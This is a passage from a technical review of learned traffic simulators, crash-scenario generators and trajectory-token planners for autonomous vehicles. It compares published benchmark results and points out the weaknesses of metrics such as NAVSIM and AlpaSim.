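| SMART | 0.7383 | 0.7175 | 0.7602 | 0.9628 |
| RosettaSim | 0.7624 | 0.7846 | 0.7414 | 0.8786 |

RosettaSim keeps the streets populated, but SMART's remaining agents behave more realistically. The paper attributes this to SMART's emptier streets, where agents have fewer chances to collide. That is plausible, but new agents that appear in bad places would also cause collisions. Yang and colleagues saw InfGen put new cars on the edge of the road or leave them standing in a lane. Comparing the models at equal traffic density would help separate the two causes.

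The ranking also depends on the details of the measure. In a robustness check in the same paper, RosettaSim's behaviour score was below InfGen's (0.690 against 0.702). But over successive windows, RosettaSim's behaviour stayed the most stable, while InfGen's declined gradually and SMART's fell sharply.

### Simulating for five minutes

Neither InfGen nor RosettaSim has results beyond about 30 seconds. Yang and colleagues explain that the self-driving car often drives off the edge of Waymo's maps even within that time. Tan and colleagues obtained larger maps, which extend 1 km around the recorded route, and ran SceneDiffuser++ for up to five minutes. They compared each window with the recordings using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where a lower value means a closer match. The last column is a plain average of the ten published measures and differs slightly from the paper's own composite.

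| Simulated time | Agents present | Agents arriving | Speed | Collisions | Average of ten measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.253 | 0.195 | 0.269 | 0.413 | 0.186 |
| 60 s | 0.305 | 0.212 | 0.306 | 0.419 | 0.205 |
| 120 s | 0.346 | 0.227 | 0.328 | 0.417 | 0.217 |
| 300 s | 0.402 | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.410 | 0.239 |

Quality declines slowly, mainly because the number of agents becomes less realistic. Each figure in the table averages all the windows in a simulation, so quality in the last minute is probably worse than the average. Collisions are unrealistic from the start, partly because the model can place a new agent in the path of the self-driving car.

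In one-minute simulations, replanning every second instead of every eight seconds lowered the collision divergence from 0.448 to 0.312, but raised the divergence for agents present from 0.278 to 0.346. A model that replans every second uses only the first second of each plan, so agents due to arrive later in a plan may never appear.

All these measures are applied to one short window of a long simulation at a time, because the public recordings are also short. A car that circled the same block for five minutes could look normal in every window. Checking whether routes, queues and journey times are realistic would need recordings of whole trips.

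### Why rare events are hard to learn and to check

Rare events barely affect the training loss. Suppose drivers swerve in one step out of 10,000, but a model gives the swerve a tenth of that probability and so generates swerves ten times too rarely. This error raises its average loss by only about 0.00014, when losses are typically around 1.5.

Checking the result is just as hard. Suppose a certain kind of crash happens once in 1,000 hours of driving. The public Waymo recordings cover 574 hours, so there is a 56% chance that the recording car was never in one. If it wasn't, the data still couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate as high as once in 190 hours. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 100 crashes, or 100,000 hours.

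Counting near misses in these recordings doesn't show how often they happen on ordinary roads, because Waymo selected eventful segments. Labelling errors could also easily outnumber real collisions.

A dangerous situation may also begin when the tested car does something that no recorded driver did. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests this by making the self-driving car depart from its recording. It then counts how many surrounding agents come dangerously close to the car and how many hit it through their own fault. Fault is judged by position and heading at first contact. The benchmark also checks for collisions among the other agents and for driving against traffic, since an agent might avoid the self-driving car only by causing a different crash.

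### Steering a generator towards a crash

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that hand-written formulas for car-following and lane-changing are designed for traffic without crashes. Its simulator gives every vehicle a small chance of overlooking other vehicles, lights or signs for a while, so crashes result from human error.

Most learned methods instead pick one vehicle and steer it towards the tested car. *SaFeR* (2026) does this with motion tokens. A next-token model trained on ordinary traffic gives the probability of each token, and at each step the program resamples the chosen vehicle's token to raise the risk of a collision. A feasibility constraint rules out tokens that are physically impossible in the situation. Choosing one token at a time is fast, but the most threatening move now may not lead to the most dangerous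 situation three seconds later.

*Adv-BMT* (2025) avoids that problem by training a token model to predict both forwards and backwards in time, so it can start from an impact and generate the approach that led to it. It doesn't need recorded crashes for training, but without them it has no examples of how people behave just before one.

Other methods let the tester choose the type of crash. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards collisions with the front, rear or side of the target car. *CCFM* (2026) uses flow matching and repeatedly corrects the generated motion so that it meets a collision constraint, while the other vehicles react normally.

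Researchers often judge such methods by counting successes. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) reports the share of runs with any collision and the share with the requested type of collision. If 60 of 100 runs end in a crash and 45 of those are the requested rear-end collision, the rates are 60% and 45%. These rates measure control over the outcome but not realism, so a generator could score 100% on both with crashes that no human driver would cause.

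### Do the generated crashes resemble real ones?

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared generated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. Real drivers braked increasingly hard in the last four seconds before impact. Vehicles from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating into the tested car and showed little sign of an emergency response. These generators reward collisions, so nothing in them encourages the simulated drivers to avoid one.

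This matters for testing because a planner has less time and room to avoid a car that accelerates toward it than one whose driver notices the danger late and brakes. The planner could fail the artificial test but handle the real situation, or developers could tune it against attacks that never happen.

Peng and colleagues' own method, CrashSim, uses a small library of real crashes. For each ordinary traffic scene, a vision-language model picks a plausible conflict, and the program retrieves a similar crash. It adapts that crash's timing and relative motion to the new road, then uses the result to guide a diffusion model trained on normal driving. Because the real crashes only guide the diffusion model, a few of them can produce many scenes. The resulting dataset has more than 4,000 crashes and near misses.

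Compared with the two earlier methods, CrashSim's vehicles brake before impact, with reaction times and braking closer to those in real crashes. Its mix of 16 crash types is also closer to US crash statistics. However, the reconstructed crashes and the national statistics also guided the generator, which explains some of this agreement. A stronger test would compare the results with crashes from a source the method did not use.

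Steering a simulation toward crashes makes them more common than they are on the road, so even realistic crashes don't show how often a car would crash in real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* also raises the probability of collisions at selected locations to save testing time. If testers know the size of the increase, they can correct for it. For example, if crashes are 100 times as likely in the simulation, each one counts as a hundredth of a crash. The corrected rate still depends on how often real drivers fail to notice what is around them, which trajectory data don't record.

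## Trajectory tokens inside the car's own planner

A self-driving car's own planner can also output motion tokens. The traffic models described so far receive boxes, maps and traffic lights prepared by other software, whereas many recent planners read camera images directly. Some, called vision-language-action models, also read instructions and write out their reasoning.

A planner that outputs trajectory tokens usually starts as a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The model converts patches of each image into lists of numbers and processes them together with the words of a prompt such as "turn left at the junction". Its output layer gives a probability to every entry in a list of words and word fragments, and developers add motion tokens to that list. After writing "a cyclist is ahead, so slow down", the model can continue with motion tokens, which the tokeniser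 converts into a path. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss for words and motion tokens.

The language model needs almost no other change, but *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the tokeniser determines both how finely the planner can specify a movement and how long the planner takes to generate one. The delay matters because a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m every tenth of a second.

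### What planner tests reward

Most of these planners report a score on NAVSIM, a test built from nuPlan recordings. The planner receives up to 1.5 seconds of sensor data and returns one four-second path. A program then simulates the car along that path, and nothing else in the scene reacts. Papers often call this closed loop, but the planner never has to continue from the results of its own driving. The score is

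NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC is normally 1 and drops to 0 if the car causes a collision, and DAC does the same if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. Papers report the result multiplied by 100. A second version of the test adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and its "extended" scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

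No part of the formula measures similarity to a human driver. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. They had perfect marks for collisions, road-keeping and time to collision, and lost nearly all of the other 5.2 points on progress, where they averaged 87.5%. A planner that was just as safe but made more progress would therefore outscore them.

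Shang and colleagues also trained the same network in three ways. On NAVSIM, it scored 82.5 when trained only to imitate people, 87.2 when trained only on the test's rules, and 88.8 when trained on both. The version trained only on rules made more progress than the version trained only on imitation but caused more collisions, and the paper calls its behaviour aggressive and unreasonable. It still scored higher, so a high NAVSIM score is not evidence of human-like driving.

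### Choosing a whole trajectory from a list

VADv2, a planner from 2024, treats a complete trajectory as a single token. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of several-second paths, and the network gives each one a probability. Shang and colleagues use the same design with 8,192 paths, found by applying k-means to human driving. Each path is a query that attends to the camera and lidar data. A softmax turns the results into probabilities, and the car follows the most likely path.

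One reason for this design is that several plans may be reasonable in the same scene, and giving each one a probability avoids averaging them. The planner also makes one choice instead of a sequence of them, so an early mistake can't spoil later tokens. Because the list is known in advance, a program can simulate every entry in every training scene and record which ones crash.

Shang and colleagues use those simulations to set the training targets. Let Sim be a path's similarity to the human one, scaled so that all the values add up to 1, and let P be its NAVSIM score between 0 and 1. The target probability is proportional to

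Sim^0.1 × P

Suppose path A has a similarity of 0.01 to what the driver did and a score of 0.3, while path B has a similarity of 0.001 and a score of 0.9. Their weights are 0.19 and 0.45, so path B gets more than twice the probability of path A although it is only a tenth as similar.

A fixed list of paths is imprecise because even its best path may fit the road poorly. Longer lists help but take more memory. In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Hydra-MDP, an earlier planner of the same type. Going from 1,024 to 16,384 paths raised its extended NAVSIM score from 85.0 to 87.4 and its training memory from 9.5 to 38.9 gigabytes. The score was still rising at that point, but with 32,768 paths, training no longer fitted on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

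SparseDriveV2 gets around this by splitting each trajectory into a path and a speed profile. It has 1,024 paths, with a point every metre for up to 50 m, and 256 speed profiles, each with one speed for each of eight half-second steps. Any path can go with any profile, which gives 262,144 trajectories. To combine a path with a profile, the program adds up the distance covered by each step and looks up that point on the path. If a profile begins with 8, 8, 7 and 6 m/s, the car is 4, 8, 11.5 and 14.5 m along its path after the first four steps.

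Scoring every combination would again be too slow, so the network first scores the paths and the profiles separately, which takes 1,280 scores, and narrows them down in two rounds to 20 of each. It then scores the 400 remaining combinations against the scene. This last step is needed because a path and a speed can each look reasonable alone but be dangerous together, as with a sharp turn at high speed.

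SparseDriveV2 scores 92.0 on NAVSIM with a small image network of 21.8 million parameters. DiffusionDriveV2, which generates its candidates by diffusion, scores slightly lower, at 91.2, with the same image network. VADv2 scores 80.9 in Sun and colleagues' comparison and 83.0 in Shang and colleagues'. Much of the improvement since VADv2 probably comes from learning the benchmark's scoring rules. SparseDriveV2 predicts each part of the NAVSIM score for its 400 candidates, combines the predictions using the benchmark's formula and picks the candidate with the highest result.

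Sun and colleagues also ran it in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. It finished 70.0% of them in time and without a traffic violation, compared with 69.1% for the next best planner, HiP-AD, a difference of two routes. Its comfort score of 18.3 was among the lowest in the comparison.

Bench2Drive also separates planners that score similarly on NAVSIM. Shang and colleagues' planner scores 90.0 on NAVSIM, two points below SparseDriveV2, but completes only 30.6% of the Bench2Drive routes. The comparison is loose because each team trained separately for the two tests, but it suggests that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence of how a planner will perform when its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later.

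### Writing the path one movement at a time

Even 262,144 trajectories are few compared with what a sequence of tokens can represent. Eight half-second tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10²⁴ different paths. AutoVLA, a 2025 planner, generates such a sequence with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its tokens are short movements chosen by k-disks, as in Trajeglish and SMART. This lets one network reason in words and then plan, using the next-token prediction it was already trained for.

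*NativeDrive* reports that AutoVLA scored 80.5 on NAVSIM after ordinary training, and *AutoVLA-D* reports 89.1 for the full version with reinforcement learning. This 8.6-point gain is larger than any difference between token formats in the studies below.

NativeDrive, published in November 2026 by researchers at the carmaker Li Auto and several universities, represents each second of movement with four tokens from a learned codebook. A five-second plan has 20 tokens, which would normally take 20 passes through a network with 8 billion parameters. NativeDrive needs five passes because it works through the plan one second at a time, predicting the four tokens for each second in parallel.

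Parallel prediction chooses each token without regard to the others in its block, but here the benefits outweighed this drawback. Block-by-block prediction scored 0.48 points higher than one-at-a-time prediction with four tokens a second, and 4.24 points higher with 16. The paper suggests that long sequences give errors more chances to build up. Four tokens also have less room to conflict within one second of movement than across a whole plan.

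The same study compared four ways of writing a path, with the same network and training:

| Format | Error after rebuilding the path, cm | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates written as text | 3.7 | 82.56 |
| FAST, which encodes the path as frequencies | 20.8 | 83.89 |
| Clustered movements, as in AutoVLA | 4.9 | 86.59 |
| Learned codebook | 1.4 | 88.11 |

Three training runs with the learned codebook scored between 88.11 and 88.37, so the gaps in the table are too large to be luck. But the scores don't closely track precision. Text is more precise than clustered movements but scored four points lower. Adding a second layer of tokens to the learned codebook made the rebuilt paths more accurate but lowered the score to 84.10, probably because the network had more tokens to predict correctly.

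Wu and colleagues found that a learned codebook transferred badly to another dataset. NativeDrive's results don't settle that concern, because its developers trained the codebook on driving from both datasets they tested on.

NativeDrive reached 88.8 when its network was also trained to draw a labelled map of the camera image. The paper also reports 93.8 for the best of six sampled plans, close to the human score of 94.8, but the program picked that plan using the test's own scores, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

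Masked diffusion also avoids a separate pass for each token. *DriveFine* (2026) uses it and adds a final pass in which a second part of the network can correct the generated tokens.

### Tokens in training, a continuous path on the road

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), use trajectory tokens in training but not on the road. According to the guide *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, the vision-language model learns to predict 128 discrete tokens that represent the accelerations and curvatures for 6.4 seconds of movement. On the road, a separate decoder produces those values by flow matching rather than choosing tokens from a vocabulary.

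Training on tokens puts the reasoning and the movement in one sequence, so the language model has to learn how they relate. The decoder then avoids the two main drawbacks of tokens, which are rounded output and the 128 passes through the large network needed to generate one path. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, the language model has 8.2 billion parameters and the decoder 2.3 billion.

NVIDIA reports that the delay in road tests was 99 milliseconds, enough time for a car at 15 m/s to travel 1.5 m. *Training Cars to Reason* adds that the tests used an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation graphics card. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer built for cars, according to the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). At the same speed, a car travels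 2.4 to 2.9 m in that time. The model writes out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it, which saves time in routine driving.

The evidence on Alpamayo's driving also comes mostly from NVIDIA. An early abstract of *Alpamayo-R1* reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation than a version that only outputs trajectories. A later abstract omits the road-departure figure and gives 35% for close encounters. In open-loop tests, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* reports that minADE fell from 0.994 to 0.868 m on difficult cases. These results all compare planning with and without written reasoning, so they don't show whether the trajectory tokens helped.

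NVIDIA also reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's driving by 48.9% over the best version trained without it. This fits the earlier findings that models need training on the results of their own actions, whatever their output format.

AutoVLA-D, also from November 2026, has no diffusion or flow decoder. Its vision-language model, with 4 billion parameters, first writes a rough plan in motion tokens, then an explanation of about 100 words, and finally the coordinates of the path as text. Its developers chose this order because instructions usually describe actions, such as yielding or turning, and so do motion tokens, while coordinates describe only where the car ends up.

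Each half-second step of the draft has three tokens, for forward movement, sideways movement and change in heading, each chosen from 256 bins. This allows almost 17 million combinations from only 768 tokens. After four seconds, the rebuilt trajectory is off by an average of 1.6 cm, compared with about 7 cm for k-means or k-disks vocabularies of the same size. But the bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so the fastest or sharpest movements fall outside it, and the average error barely reflects them.

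A four-second draft adds 24 tokens to the output, and the explanation adds far more. The paper lists the extra decoding time as a limitation.

### Discrete against continuous output

NativeDrive and AutoVLA-D each compare discrete and continuous output within one network. Such a comparison is better evidence than one between planners from different teams. AutoVLA-D calls its text coordinates continuous, although the model still generates them token by token.

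| Study | Final output | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| NativeDrive | Learned motion tokens | 88.11 |
| NativeDrive | Flow decoder | 84.44 |
| NativeDrive | Flow decoder, trained alongside motion tokens | 88.40 |
| AutoVLA-D | Motion tokens | 87.75 |
| AutoVLA-D | Coordinates as text | 88.49 |
| AutoVLA-D | Coordinates as text, after a draft in motion tokens | 90.75 |

In each half of the table, the best result came from training with motion tokens and then using a different format for the final path. However, NativeDrive's best score for a single plan was 88.8, with motion tokens as the final output and the added map-drawing task. Tokens added 4.0 points to NativeDrive's flow decoder and 2.3 points to AutoVLA-D's text coordinates. Drafting the plan in coordinates instead of tokens raised AutoVLA-D's score only to 88.96, so the improvement doesn't come simply from writing the plan twice.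 AutoVLA-D's NAVSIM figures come from single training runs, but its 2.3-point gain is many times the variation between NativeDrive's repeated runs.

It is less clear whether tokens make a better final output than a continuous path. NativeDrive's tokens beat its flow decoder when each was trained alone, and nearly matched it when the decoder was trained jointly with tokens. In an open-loop test on Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which concentrates on unusual situations, the jointly trained flow decoder did better. Its average error over five seconds was 2.70 m, against 2.93 m for the token version, and its score from human raters was 7.86, against 7.75.

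Text was the worst format in NativeDrive but the best direct output in AutoVLA-D. One likely reason is that AutoVLA-D rescales each coordinate by the average and spread for its time step before writing it, so the model works with numbers of similar size throughout the plan. Its model also had written reasoning to learn from. How a planner writes its numbers may matter as much as whether they come from a fixed list.

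Some researchers keep a vocabulary but remove the rounding. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) splits the target for each recorded acceleration between the two nearest tokens. With tokens at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s², an acceleration of 1.3 gets targets of 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted average, 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5, is exactly 1.3. But the planner also averages its predictions, which brings back the T-junction problem that tokens were meant to solve. If it gives equal probability to braking at 3 m/s² and accelerating at 1 m/s², the average is gentle braking at 1 m/s², which may be something no driver would do.

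*The Compression Gap* (2026) raises a different concern, based on work with robot arms. A better vision network may not lead to better actions, because all visual information must pass through a codebook of fixed size before it can affect the movement. None of the driving studies above tests this, since each keeps its vision network fixed while changing the output.

AutoVLA-D also has closed-loop results, from NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images and puts the car on course for a collision. The figures average ten runs:

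| Vision-language model | Collisions without the token draft | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 68% | 39% |

The draft prevented more than 40% of the larger model's crashes, but in an open-loop test that model's average distance from the recorded human path was 0.30 m with or without it. This distance therefore did not reflect the improvement. The remaining crash rates are high because every scenario is an emergency, and they don't measure how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

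### A small camera planner beats Alpamayo

In November 2026, the research lab KE:SAI released a planner with 68 million parameters that did better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. Alpamayo 1 is about 150 times larger. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes training the planner in under a day on eight graphics cards, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of its own driving data.

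The planner's only inputs are a front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the intended route. It produces its path with a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching, and has no language model or motion tokens. So a planner can do well in AlpaSim without written reasoning, a large network or motion tokens.

But the result doesn't show that continuous output beats tokens, because Alpamayo's final path also comes from flow matching and the two planners differ in size, data, inputs and training. About seven hours of KE:SAI's data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped the network adjust to the simulator's images. The page for NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) also lists KE:SAI with NVIDIA, so KE:SAI has some connection to the test.

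Small differences in AlpaSim results can also be noise. *Alpamayo distillation* compares Alpamayo 1.5 with a version 35% smaller, running each once on the same 32 scenes. Both passed 75% of the scenes, and their at-fault collision rates of 9.4% and 12.5% amount to three and four crashes. After a test on 94 scenes, *SIMFORGE D1.5* concludes that the differences are too weak to rank the models.

KE:SAI attributes its planner's performance largely to training. A network that receives the car's speed from the start can learn to keep that speed, which is right most of the time but makes it brake too late when the car ahead slows. A network that always receives route points can learn to steer towards them even when they lie off the road. KE:SAI therefore first trains the network to recognise roads and vehicles, then adds the speed as an input, and finally adds the route points. In the last stage,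 it hides each of the three points 91% of the time, so three quarters of the examples have no route points. A planner built on motion tokens could learn the same two shortcuts.
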